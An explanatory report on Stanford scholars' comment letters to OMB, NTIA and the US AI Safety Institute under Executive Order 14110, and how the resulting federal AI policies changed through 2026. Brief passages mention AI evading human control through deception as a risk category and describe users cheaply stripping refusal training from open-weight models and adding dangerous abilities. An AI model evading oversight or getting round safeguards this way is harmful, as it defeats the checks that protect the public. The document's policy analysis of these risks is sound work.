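# Stanford's Comments on the Consultations under Biden's AI Executive Order, 2023 to 2024

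## What did the executive order ask the public, and who at Stanford answered?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can withdraw it. This one set policy on AI safety, civil rights, immigration, government hiring and many other subjects, and several of its tasks led agencies to ask the public for advice. Between November 2023 and September 2024, scholars connected with Stanford University's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) sent four letters in reply. Two were about the government's own use of AI, one was about models that anyone can download, and one was about how developers should guard against misuse.

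### What Biden ordered

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register. It opens with eight general principles, and most of the rest is instructions. In *By the Numbers* (2023), an analysis published about two weeks after the signing, Stanford HAI counted 150 requirements and more than 50 federal bodies with lead responsibility for them. About 72 percent of the requirements had a deadline, nearly always within a year. The Executive Office of the President had the most requirements, with 25, followed by the Department of Commerce, with 24. All the agencies that received the four Stanford letters are part of one of these two bodies.

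Section 2 directed agencies to consider the views of industry, academia, civil society, labor unions and others, but only "as feasible". Other sections were firmer and set deadlines. The Secretary of Labor had 45 days to ask the public which occupations were short of American workers. Section 4.6 gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to hold a public consultation on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and to report back.

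A foundation model is a large AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, that has learned from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. Its weights are the learned numbers that determine what it does, so anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Under the order's definition, a foundation model was "dual-use" if it had at least tens of billions of parameters, worked across a wide range of contexts, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Biden gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. This matters a great deal when the weights can be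 downloaded, because users can remove the safeguards. Section 4.6 described both that risk and the benefits to innovation and research, including safety research.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, ran this consultation. It issued its request in February 2024 and cited the order as the reason.

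In the other two consultations that concern Stanford, agencies asked the public to comment on drafts. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' budgets and management, had drafted a memorandum on how those agencies should govern their own AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that develops technical standards and guidance, had to produce guidelines for managing the risks of dual-use foundation models. Part of that work was assigned to the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced two days after Biden signed the order. The institute published draft guidelines on misuse for comment in the summer of 2024.

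### How a consultation works

In a request for comment or a "request for information", a federal agency publishes a draft or a list of questions and invites anyone to respond by a certain date. The Office of Management and Budget's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) is a typical example. It appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, on 3 November 2023 and gave the public until 5 December to respond. Commenters filed through regulations.gov, and OMB warned them that their submissions might become public. OMB asked eight questions, but commenters didn't have to answer all of them and could raise other points.

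Two of OMB's eight questions matter most here. OMB proposed a list of AI uses that it would presume affected people's rights or safety, and it asked whether to add, remove or revise any. It also asked whether its "minimum practices", the safeguards agencies would have to apply to such uses, were a suitable baseline for every agency. The other questions covered topics such as the powers of the new Chief AI Officers, generative AI, contracts, and what agencies should disclose in their yearly inventories of AI uses.

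OMB was drafting instructions for other agencies, NTIA was preparing a report, and the AI Safety Institute was writing voluntary guidelines. None of these was a binding regulation made through the usual notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency has to respond to significant objections and a court may strike the rule down if it doesn't. NTIA came closest to having a duty to consider comments, because Section 4.6 told Commerce to base its report to the president on the input it received, but it could still decide which input persuaded it.

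A letter can influence the drafters only by giving them an argument or fact they lacked, or by showing them that people they respect hold a view they were already weighing. It also leaves a record that outsiders can compare with the final text. A match is weak evidence of influence, because other commenters may have asked for the same thing and the agency may have been planning to do it anyway.

### The Stanford groups and the four letters

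HAI is the broadest of the three groups, an interdisciplinary institute with its own policy staff. CRFM is part of HAI. The center's director, the computer scientist Percy Liang, and its society lead, Rishi Bommasani, study how to test foundation models and how much their developers disclose. RegLab is part of Stanford Law School. Its director, Daniel Ho, is a professor of law and political science and a senior fellow at HAI.

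RegLab builds and tests data tools with government agencies. At the Department of Labor, for example, it took part in work on AI for examining benefits claims, including randomized tests of how claims examiners work with an AI system. Its people therefore had practical experience with the kind of AI use OMB proposed to govern. They also had a stake in the outcome, because heavier procedures for government AI would apply to projects like theirs.

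Ho and five co-authors wrote to OMB on 30 November 2023, praising much of the draft but objecting to applying one set of safeguards to every use of AI in a benefits program (Stanford RegLab, 2023). Four days later, Ho, Liang and five others sent OMB a much shorter letter about open-source software (Ho and Liang, 2023). Stanford HAI's *Response NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), written for NTIA's consultation and led by researchers at Stanford and Princeton, has 21 signers, the most of the four responses. The last response, Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024), proposes improvements to guidelines that its five authors broadly supported.

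| Date | Letter | Agency | Question asked | Signers | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2023 | Stanford RegLab | OMB | Does the draft memo set the right rules for agencies' own use of AI? | 6 | Fit the safeguards to the risk, and narrow the "rights-impacting" category that triggers them |
| 4 December 2023 | Ho and Liang, with five others | OMB | The same | 7 | Tie the memo to existing federal policy in favor of open-source software |
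| 27 March 2024 | Stanford HAI, with Princeton and others | NTIA | What are the risks and benefits of dual-use foundation models with widely available weights, and what policy suits them? | 21 | Judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning what they add to the risk from closed models and existing technology |
| 9 September 2024 | Stanford HAI | US AI Safety Institute, NIST | Are the draft guidelines on managing misuse risk sound? | 5 | Strengthen the guidance on reproducible tests, outside testing and monitoring after release |

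Other Stanford scholars may have written too. The order led to more consultations than these, including OMB's spring 2024 request for information about how agencies should buy AI. The Future of Privacy Forum announced its reply to that request in *FPF Responds to the OMB's Request for Information*. For the first half of 2024, Stanford HAI's *Policy Publications* page lists only two responses to federal requests, the one to NTIA and one on global development. Bommasani's list of policy work includes no further Stanford letter under the order. Both lists could omit a professor who wrote in alone.

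### In whose name

None of the four letters is a statement by Stanford University, and most are not, strictly, statements by the groups either. The RegLab letter is ambiguous. It carries the lab's address and email at the top, and Stanford HAI's *Responses to OMB's Request for Comment on Draft Policy Guidance* (2023) presents it as a response "on Behalf of Stanford RegLab", but its authors write on the fourth page, "We write in our individual capacity." Their own description seems the better guide. Ho and Kit Rodolfa ran the lab, as director and research director, while the others' standing came largely from public service. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had been a justice of the California Supreme Court, Jennifer Pahlka a deputy chief technology officer of the United States, and Gerald Ray an official of the Social Security Administration for over three decades. Amy Perez had worked on unemployment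 insurance at the Department of Labor.

The seven people who signed the open-source letter also wrote "as individuals". Four of them held no Stanford post: Pahlka, publisher Tim O'Reilly, former US chief technology officer Todd Park and former US chief data scientist DJ Patil.

The signers of the NTIA letter write in their personal capacities and may not reflect the views of their organizations, according to a footnote on the fifth page. Many of those organizations were outside Stanford. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were at Princeton, Stefano Maffulli led the Open Source Initiative, and Stella Biderman led EleutherAI, a nonprofit that releases open models. At least two signers therefore came from organizations with a direct interest in the answer. Stanford HAI's summary page, *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024), credits "Researchers from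 Stanford HAI" in its author line without indicating that others signed, although the summary does mention "other institutions".

Only the letter to the AI Safety Institute lacks a disclaimer. All five authors give a Stanford affiliation, though one, Alexander Wan, was then also an undergraduate at Berkeley.

"Stanford's position" is therefore shorthand for the views of an overlapping set of people. The four letters have 39 signatures from 31 people. Only Ho signed all four, and Liang signed three. Ho also sat on the National AI Advisory Committee and advised the Department of Labor on responsible AI. On 6 December 2023, he testified on the order and OMB's draft before a House subcommittee, according to Stanford Law School's *Policy Experts from SLS's RegLab Provide Input to Congress and OMB*. Because he had these other ways to reach the government, it is even harder to credit any change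 in policy to a letter.

### Two related letters

Some of the same people had written to NTIA before the executive order. In June 2023 the agency was asking how to hold AI developers accountable, and five researchers answered in *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), from Stanford CRFM and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Their premise was that "we cannot govern what we cannot see". They wanted the government to track which products depend on which foundation models, much as car regulators trace a faulty batch of brakes to recall it. They also wanted public money for public tests of models, and a requirement that every developer give outside researchers access. They supported open-source models with conditions. Developers should test a model transparently before releasing it, companies that build products on it should be accountable for those products,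 and the government should strengthen the defenses of likely targets such as social media platforms and vulnerable software. They counted a model as "open-source" only if researchers could reproduce its training. By March 2024 the NTIA signers had adopted the order's looser test, which was whether a model's weights were widely available.

The other letter does fall under the order but covers a different subject. Biden had told the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) to publish a playbook on AI in global development within a year, and USAID asked for information to help write it. Meinhardt, Friedman and Badi Uz Zaman (2024) and eight co-authors from HAI and The Asia Foundation, a nonprofit that works on development in Asia, replied on 1 March 2024 in *Response to USAID's Request for Information on AI in Global Development Playbook*. They argued that the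 playbook should start from local perspectives and fit the circumstances of "Global Majority" countries, roughly those outside the rich West. They also described the barriers that keep these countries from using AI, identified two areas where it might advance the UN's development goals, and drew lessons from AI policies that some of them had already tried. Four of the eleven, Caroline Meinhardt, Daniel Zhang, Kevin Klyman and Marietje Schaake, also signed the letter to NTIA later that month.

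### Tracking the order, and its end

Stanford researchers also checked on the agencies they were advising. HAI, RegLab and CRFM kept a public spreadsheet with a row for each of the 150 requirements and a column for any duty to consult the public. They had reason to be wary, because in 2022 HAI and RegLab had found that agencies' work to carry out two earlier executive orders and a statute on AI was weak and inconsistent.

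Implementation was better this time but hard to verify. According to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, the White House said it had completed 21 requirements due within 90 days, and the researchers could confirm 11. At 180 days they could confirm 49 of 69. Some of the unconfirmed requirements may have been met, because the researchers counted one as implemented only if they found enough public evidence apart from the White House's own fact sheet. For example, in January 2024 the White House listed the requirement that companies report on their most powerful models as done. Stanford HAI's spreadsheet lists it as "in progress" because Commerce had not disclosed details such as which companies had to comply.

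The researchers had noted in November 2023 that a change of president could undo the order. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later, he issued another order (Federal Register, 2025) telling his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the revoked order.

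## How did they want federal agencies to govern their own use of AI?

The six signers of the RegLab letter accepted that government AI needed rules, but they disagreed with OMB about which uses of AI the rules should apply to. The second letter, on open-source software, made a much smaller request, which came closer to being met in full.

### What OMB proposed

Most of the safeguards in OMB's *AI in Government Memo draft for public review* (2023) depended on its definition of "rights-impacting" AI. An agency's AI met the definition if its output "serves as a basis for" a decision or action with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's or community's civil rights, equal opportunities, or access to critical resources and services. OMB would also presume AI to be rights-impacting if agencies used it to "control or meaningfully influence" the outcomes of certain activities,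 including facial matching by police, asylum decisions, tenant screening and hiring. The list also included decisions about access to "government benefits or services", which OMB did not define.

Agencies had to follow fourteen minimum practices for rights-impacting AI, eight of which also applied to AI that affected safety. For both kinds, the agency had to write an impact assessment, test the AI in realistic conditions, and have someone uninvolved in its development evaluate it. It then had to monitor the AI, correct new risks, train the staff who used it, keep people involved in high-risk decisions, and describe the system in a public inventory. For rights-impacting AI alone, the agency also had to check for discrimination before use, watch for it afterward, consult affected groups, notify people when AI influenced a decision about them, let them appeal to a human, and let them opt out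 where practicable.

Agencies had until 1 August 2024 to comply or stop using the AI. An agency's Chief AI Officer, the senior official responsible for its use of AI, could exempt a listed use after a written risk assessment, or waive individual practices. The officer had to report each decision to OMB within 30 days.

### What the RegLab signers praised, and their four edits

Stanford RegLab supported much of this. The signers welcomed the Chief AI Officers but warned that these officers would achieve little without staff, money and authority. They liked the plan to hire technical specialists and wanted existing civil servants trained too, partly because they feared agencies would depend too heavily on vendors. They also backed contracts that kept the government's rights to its own data, and suggested that vendors might have to show agencies source code, model weights or training data.

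They especially valued real-world testing, which can reveal problems that a laboratory test would miss. A model built on one hospital's patient records can perform far worse at another hospital, and staff may trust an AI tool too much or ignore it.

Their central objection was that the definition could "conceivably swallow up most applications of AI". Read literally, it might reach campsite permits, the price a postal clerk charges for a package, some 40,000 grant applications a year at the National Science Foundation, and more than 600,000 patent applications. The signers saw no sense in one fixed set of procedures for all of these, and proposed four changes:

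- In the definition, "serves as the principal basis for" would replace "serves as a basis for".
- In the test for listed uses, "control or substantially influence" would replace "control or meaningfully influence".
- The item on benefits would cover only "significant government benefits or services", or OMB would define a narrower set of high-risk programs.
- An agency that could not adequately mitigate a tool's disparities would have to reject it only if the tool also "does not reduce disparities relative to existing baselines".

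Officials could grant exemptions, but the commenters expected few, because applying every procedure is safer for an official than exempting a tool and facing scrutiny if something later goes wrong. They recalled that modern GPS satellites had received outdated software because officials mistook a passing example in policy guidance for a requirement.

### Four uses at Social Security

The RegLab signers described several ways AI might help with appeals of the Social Security Administration's disability decisions. These examples show what the edits would have changed.

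The agency might use AI to turn scanned medical records into searchable text. The records are evidence for a claim, so the output is arguably "a basis" for the decision, and a cautious official would apply all fourteen practices. Under the proposed wording, the practices would not apply, because the output would not be the principal basis for granting or refusing the claim.

AI that only sets the order in which adjudicators take up cases affects how long people wait, though not who is entitled to benefits. The wait is surely material to someone too ill to work. The draft could be read as covering or excluding this use, while the signers' version would almost certainly exclude it.

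An AI tool that flags possible errors in draft decisions can change outcomes, so the draft would probably cover it. The edits would usually exclude it, since an adjudicator still decides. The list of presumed uses might still cover it if adjudicators followed the flags so often that the tool "substantially" influenced the results. AI that decides the claim itself would be rights-impacting under both versions.

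The signers' argument is strong for the scanner, because anyone can find its mistakes by checking the page. It is weaker for the software that orders the queue, which could regularly put one group of claimants last. That pattern would be hard to see from any single file, and under the narrower wording the memo would not require the agency to look for it.

Their most extreme example was the Postal Service, which began using machines to read digits in 1965. They wrote that letting people opt out of digit recognition when they mail a letter would be absurd, and that sorting by hand could threaten the service's finances. OMB's draft probably would not have required such an opt-out, because it called for one only "where practicable". The example is more convincing as a warning about timid officials. As late as 2023, the Internal Revenue Service still had people type in the digits from paper tax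 returns, and it had a backlog of 10.2 million unprocessed returns.

### Fitting the process to the risk

The RegLab signers took their general principle from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about Social Security disability benefits. The Court held that the government could stop George Eldridge's payments before holding an evidentiary hearing. It weighed the importance of the benefit to the recipient, the risk of a mistaken decision, how much that risk would fall with more procedure, and the cost to the government. The signers argued that OMB had ignored this kind of weighing by writing a binary rule, under which a use of AI triggered either all of the special procedures or none of them.

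*Mathews* supports the principle better than it supports the edits. It concerns the constitutional minimum, and OMB was free to require more. The *Mathews* test also depends on the risk of error, which an agency may not know until it has tested the tool, and a narrower definition would remove the memo's duty to test the tools it excluded.

OMB wanted agencies to consult "affected groups" and to consider not deploying the AI if the feedback was negative. The signers valued consultation but feared that agencies would fall back on formal rulemaking, which took about four years on average in 16 cases studied by the Government Accountability Office. They also thought it pointless to ask the public about internal tools such as document search, and self-defeating to ask tax evaders about software meant to detect them. Because someone in any large group will object, they proposed that agencies instead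 consider what the feedback implied for the tool's design and use.

On notice and explanation, they asked what an agency would have to add to the reasons it already gives when it denies a benefit. In their view, a judge who explains a ruling shouldn't also have to explain the search algorithm that found the precedents. They doubted that reliable explanations of individual AI outputs were technically possible, and preferred disclosure about the system as a whole.

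Appeals raised a similar problem. Benefits programs already had human review, which a separate channel for "AI appeals" would duplicate. The signers added that individual appeals are poor at correcting systemic errors. An agency could learn more by comparing AI-assisted decisions with a representative set made without AI. This is a good way to find patterns of mistakes, but it can only supplement appeals because it doesn't by itself get benefits to someone the agency wrongly refused.

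### Disparities and the existing baseline

Under the draft, an agency should not use an AI tool if it found significant disparities in the tool's performance across demographic groups and could not adequately mitigate them. The RegLab signers pointed out that the process the tool replaced might be worse. If human decisions produce a larger racial gap than the tool does, rejecting the tool preserves the larger gap.

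The logic is sound, but their wording would be hard to apply. An agency would have to measure both the old process and the new tool, and the signers reported that 21 of 25 agencies had described serious data problems in their plans for assessing equity. Many had no demographic data at all. The proposed sentence also sets no minimum improvement, so a tool that slightly narrowed a large gap would pass. Nor does it give agencies the rule they would need to decide whether a tool is better than the baseline when one group gains and another loses.

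### The case for wide coverage

Other commenters wanted OMB to cover more uses of AI and allow fewer exceptions. OMB received 208 submissions, and its published reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), summarizes the requests without naming the commenters. Some wanted OMB to expand its list of presumed uses, even to include all AI in healthcare. Some wanted time limits on waivers, or no waivers. Others asked for stricter requirements to notify individuals, or for a ban on uses such as predictive policing and emotion recognition.

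The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, objected to the phrase "principal basis," which the RegLab signers had proposed. In *OMB Finalizes Long Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use*, its response to the final memo, EPIC called for coverage beyond systems that serve as the principal basis for a decision.

A broad definition makes sense because people tend to defer to automated recommendations, so the official who signs a decision may not really be making it. A narrow definition would also give agencies a reason to describe their software as merely advisory, a judgment they make themselves. In fraud detection, for example, software selects the suspects even if a human formally stops the payments.

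Broad coverage can also harm people, though they are harder to identify. Stanford RegLab noted that 97 percent of unemployment applications led to timely payment before the pandemic and fewer than 60 percent when claims surged. If fourteen practices delay a tool that would have sped up payment, applicants wait longer for their money. The figures show that the old systems were failing, but not that AI would have fixed them or how much delay the practices would have caused. Neither side gave OMB an estimate of that delay for a typical tool, although the dispute largely depends on it.

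### Open-source software

In its draft memo, OMB told agencies to give AI developers access to open-source libraries, whose code anyone may view, use, change and distribute. But the draft had no general requirement to publish the government's own AI code. Ho, Liang and their five co-signers asked OMB to link the memo explicitly to M-16-21, its 2016 policy on federal source code. That policy favored open-source software and set up a pilot in which agencies would release at least 20 percent of new custom code as open source.

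They argued that sharing code saves work and improves security, because outside readers can find flaws that its owners missed and hiding code does not make it safe. The security argument is most convincing for popular libraries that many programmers inspect. An agency's specialized program may attract few readers, and those few may include an attacker.

A footnote distinguishes open-source software from "open" foundation models. A program is open if its source code is, but the openness of a foundation model also depends on its weights, data, documentation and the computing power needed to use it. The signers thought worries about a few large models, the subject of the later letter to NTIA, should not weaken the government's commitment to open software. Most federal AI at the time did not use such models.

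### What OMB changed

OMB published the final memo, M-24-10, in March 2024 as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The table compares it with the draft, the RegLab requests and M-25-21, the memo that replaced it in April 2025.

| Point | Draft, 2023 | RegLab's request | M-24-10, 2024 | M-25-21, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's role in the decision | "a basis" | "the principal basis" | "a principal basis" | "a principal basis" |
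| Test for listed uses | "meaningfully influence" | "substantially influence" | "significantly influence" | "a principal basis" |
| Benefits on the list | All "government benefits or services" | "Significant" ones, or a defined high-risk set | "Critical government resources or services" | "Critical federal services, processes, and benefits", and continued eligibility for ongoing benefits |
| Disparities the agency can't mitigate | Don't use the tool | Don't use it unless it improves on the baseline | Stop using it for decisions if the risk of unlawful discrimination remains | No separate test for disparities |
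| Notice to individuals | When AI meaningfully influences a decision | No separate notice for every AI system | When AI results in an adverse decision | No separate requirement |
| Appeals | Human review and remedy | Use existing channels | Agencies may use existing channels | Agencies may use existing channels |
| Opt-out | Where practicable | Not for tools deep inside a process | Where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible |

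OMB did include "principal basis" in the final text, but with "a" instead of "the". This kept some decisions that relied on both AI and other evidence within the rules, since a medical report and an AI score could each be *a* principal basis for refusing a claim, but only one could be *the* principal basis. OMB also limited the definition to decisions about "a specific individual or entity" and dropped effects on communities, a narrowing that the RegLab letter had not requested.

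OMB kept the binary structure. Some commenters had proposed tiers of high, limited and low risk, as in the European Union's AI Act, but OMB replied that its own method was "more streamlined". It also didn't treat every assistive tool as harmless. The RegLab signers had listed summarization among their examples of lower-level assistance, but OMB wrote that testing a text summarizer would be very different for news articles than for veterans' benefits applications.

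OMB moved toward the other side on exemptions. It required agencies to publish a summary and justification of every waiver and every finding that a listed use was not in fact rights-impacting, and to recertify them each year. These requirements make abuse easier to detect, but they also increase the scrutiny that the RegLab signers thought would discourage officials from granting exemptions.

The signers got more of what they wanted on appeals and feedback. Agencies could adapt their existing appeals processes, and they no longer had to consider dropping the AI because of negative comments. An agency had to stop only if it concluded that the use would do more harm than good. For fraud investigations, it could consult a representative group instead of the suspect. Existing legal obligations now governed explanations. OMB strengthened the consultation requirement in one respect by removing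 the words "to the extent practicable".

OMB rejected the baseline test for disparities, at least in the form proposed. It narrowed the duty to stop using a tool to cases where the agency could not adequately mitigate a risk of unlawful discrimination. But it used the baseline idea elsewhere, by letting a Chief AI Officer waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair. OMB also gave agencies four more months, until 1 December 2024.

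These changes fit the RegLab letter, but OMB attributes the complaint about breadth to "some commenters", so others besides the signers made it. The final memo is more closely linked to the open-source letter. OMB reported that some commenters wanted the memo to rely explicitly on M-16-21, and the final text cites that policy. It also goes beyond the letter's request by requiring agencies to publish their custom AI code unless an exception applied, such as a risk to privacy or national security. OMB counted model weights as part of that code, although the letter's footnote had distinguished the two, and told agencies to check whether a model could reveal sensitive training data before releasing it.

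### The rule in late 2026

The Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. *White House Releases New Policies on Federal Agency AI Use and Procurement* (2025) quotes Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, who blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The RegLab signers had also complained of red tape, but wanted to keep extensive safeguards for AI used to decide important claims. M-25-21 reduced the safeguards for those uses as well.

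The new memo merges rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one "high-impact" category and sets seven minimum practices, according to the unofficial full text in AGORA's public archive of AI policies (*Memo 25-21*, 2025). It keeps testing, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals and public feedback. Agencies no longer have to tell people individually that AI contributed to an adverse decision, which makes it harder to challenge the AI's part in the decision. Agencies still have to share custom AI code within the government, but must release it publicly only "where practicable".

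The phrase "a principal basis" remains in the rules and now has a larger role. In 2024, a listed use was presumed to fall under the rules if AI significantly influenced the outcome, and the agency had to justify exempting it. Now the presumption applies only when AI is a principal basis for the decision. A tool that merely assists an official may not be covered in the first place, so the agency may have no exemption to justify.

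M-25-21 appears to remain the governing memo. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 page *Emerging Technology* treats it as the successor to M-24-10 and calls its approach more flexible and agency-driven. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put the minimum practices in place.

Federal hiring has since tested the narrower wording. Pre-employment screening is on the 2025 list of presumed high-impact uses. Yet FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told agencies in August 2026 that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants likely falls outside the category that needs extra risk management. *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (Robles, 2026) adds that OPM was exploring new AI tools for USAJOBS, the federal job site. If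 agencies follow OPM's reading, M-25-21 will not give applicants a right to human review when such a tool rates them badly, although employment discrimination law will still apply.

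## What did they tell the government about models anyone can download?

The signers of the open-source software letter had set aside the question of whether developers should publish the weights of powerful AI models. NTIA raised it on 21 February 2024 in its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which gave the public five weeks to answer about forty questions. NTIA asked how long an open model takes to match a closed one, how many people must have the weights before they count as "widely available", and whether anyone can regain control of weights that have already spread. It also asked how the security risks of open models compare with those of closed models and of other software and information.

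That comparison was the core of Stanford HAI's letter. Its signers wanted the government to judge open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond those alternatives. Some of them had made the same argument before NTIA asked for comments, in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a December policy brief that called marginal risk the critical question and found little evidence of it.

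### How to measure marginal risk

If an open language model gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen that anyone can already find online, it adds little risk. The comparison with closed models is more about control. A company that runs its own model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut users off, but it loses most of that control once it publishes the weights. How much that loss matters depends on how well the controls work, because users also get around the safeguards on closed models.

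The signers took their method from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The paper's 25 authors included many of the signers, as well as employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, companies that release or host open models. They adapted their framework from threat modeling in computer security. In the letter it has five parts:

1. **Threat model.** Say what the attack is, who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone hacker and a government would use the same model differently.
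2. **Existing attacks and defenses.** Describe how serious the problem already is without open models, and what limits it, such as spam filters or criminal law. The paper treats these as two separate steps.
3. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what the open model adds. An email filter may catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.
4. **Resilience.** Estimate how easily defenses could adapt, including with the help of AI.
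5. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion depends on, such as a forecast of how capable or cheap models will become.

Kapoor and colleagues then chose one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and marked whether it covered each step fully, partly or not at all. They found no evidence of marginal risk in four of the studies, which covered cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons and spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to a particular victim). The biological weapons study also left out the existing level of risk, the ease of defending against new risks, and its own assumptions. The studies of voice-cloning scams and of sexual images made without consent did better but were still incomplete.

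Only David Thiel and colleagues' 2023 study of child sexual abuse material covered every step. It showed a marginal risk that existing measures did not adequately address. One concern was that AI-generated material could overwhelm the police who investigate such crimes.

This review is better evidence about the state of the research than about the dangers. Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete study wasn't necessarily flawed, only insufficient by itself to show added risk. A single study is also a small sample of a field, and the one on voice cloning dated from 2019. The strongest reason not to treat a gap in the research as a sign of low risk is that they marked the study of non-consensual sexual images as incomplete, then found a considerable marginal risk in their own analysis.

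### Two cases with opposite results

They illustrated the framework with one other analysis, of automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers had tools for this long before language models, including "fuzzers", which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks. Defenders used the same tools, and some companies paid outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. A closed model was not clearly safer either, because its developer would struggle to distinguish an attacker looking for flaws from an engineer trying to fix them. Language models were also helping defenders, for example by extending the coverage of a popular fuzzer.

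They rated the marginal risk as low. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and use them, and that more capable models would not dramatically shift the balance toward attackers. The rating describes the models of early 2024 and shouldn't be used to judge those of 2026.

Non-consensual intimate imagery includes sexual images of real people that someone has altered or generated without their consent. This abuse also predates open models, since people used photo editors, and users of one automated service made more than 100,000 such images. But open models made it worse. Users could adapt a model to depict a specific person, and once they shared the adapted version, others needed little skill to use it. The developer of a closed model could block such requests, but users could easily remove the block from an open model. Kapoor and colleagues pointed to several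 incidents that had already harmed people.

Defense looked difficult too. The models could run on an ordinary laptop, so nobody could realistically recall them. The authors thought it was more feasible to act against models that people had adapted for abuse and against the spread of the images. However, they expected some of the trade to move to encrypted or anonymous services.

### What the signers asked for

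The signers therefore preferred to intervene "downstream" of the weights, at the points where a model's output reaches a victim or a target. They wanted stronger defenses there and better ways to trace how people use models. They also asked NTIA to direct agencies to assess marginal risk, fund research on it and consider it when buying AI. They said the government should consider requiring developers to disclose more to officials and the public.

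Their main warning was that making developers liable for harm caused by users would burden open developers more, because closed developers can at least monitor their users and open developers usually can't. Bommasani and colleagues had already raised the same concern about licensing. *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (*Science*, 2024), a later version of their brief, again stressed that rules which never mention open models can still affect open and closed developers unequally. The point about unequal burdens is sound, but it can also support the opposite policy, since a developer that can't control a dangerous model after release has a reason to take more care before releasing it.

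The signers were also worried about losing the benefits of open models. They named several, and conceded limits to most of them:

| Claimed benefit | How open weights help | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Companies can adapt a model to their own data without sending it to anyone, and developers can add languages such as Thai | Open developers usually don't see how people use their models, which makes improvement harder |
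| Safety research | Outsiders can study how a model works and test its safeguards | Some research, such as work on bias, also needs the training data |
| Transparency | Auditors and journalists can examine the model | The weights don't reveal data sources, labor practices or effects on users |
| Competition | Smaller companies can build products without paying to train a model | The market for AI chips stays concentrated |
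| Less reliance on one model | Customized models are less likely to share the same flaws | Most developers build on the same few open models |

Kapoor and colleagues pointed out the limit on innovation, and the signers conceded the other limits in the letter itself. On transparency, the signers cited Stanford's 2023 index of how much developers disclose, in which open developers did better in nine of 13 areas. This shows that openness and disclosure go together, but companies that already favored disclosure may have been more willing to publish weights.

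The signers asked for stronger evidence of risks than they gave for these benefits. They wanted "substantial empirical evidence" before the government imposed substantive requirements on developers, yet they stated flatly that open models "significantly advance innovation", citing a few examples. Kapoor and colleagues were more candid, writing that the size of the economic benefits was "largely undocumented". They added that if customers choose a model mainly for its quality, openness may not bring the lower costs and wider choice that its supporters expect.

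One can defend the difference by saying that a government needs better evidence to restrict something than to leave it alone. That principle determines who has to prove their case, but it doesn't show that the benefits are large. Testing the benefits equally would mean checking whether a closed model, or access for vetted researchers only, could also provide them.

### The case for caution

Caleb Withers, of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made much of the opposing case to NTIA. His *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024) argued that release is "effectively irreversible". If someone later discovers that a model can do something dangerous, its developer can't recall it. The developer also can't rely on the safeguards it built in, because training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly leaves the underlying abilities in place, and users can undo that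 training cheaply. NTIA later cited an estimate that this cost less than $200 for a version of Meta's Llama 2.

Users can also add abilities to a model. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which resulted from the consultation, quotes a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about Evo, an open model trained on DNA. Less than a month after its release, someone had trained it further on data about viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous capability "is far from final". Withers worried that governments could do the same with private collections of hacking data. He also pointed out that the United States was restricting exports of AI chips to China while American companies gave away models that Chinese laboratories might have been unable to train without those chips.

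These arguments make it risky to wait for evidence of harm. If the evidence comes from an open model that people are already misusing, restrictions on that model will come too late. NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after a model's release.

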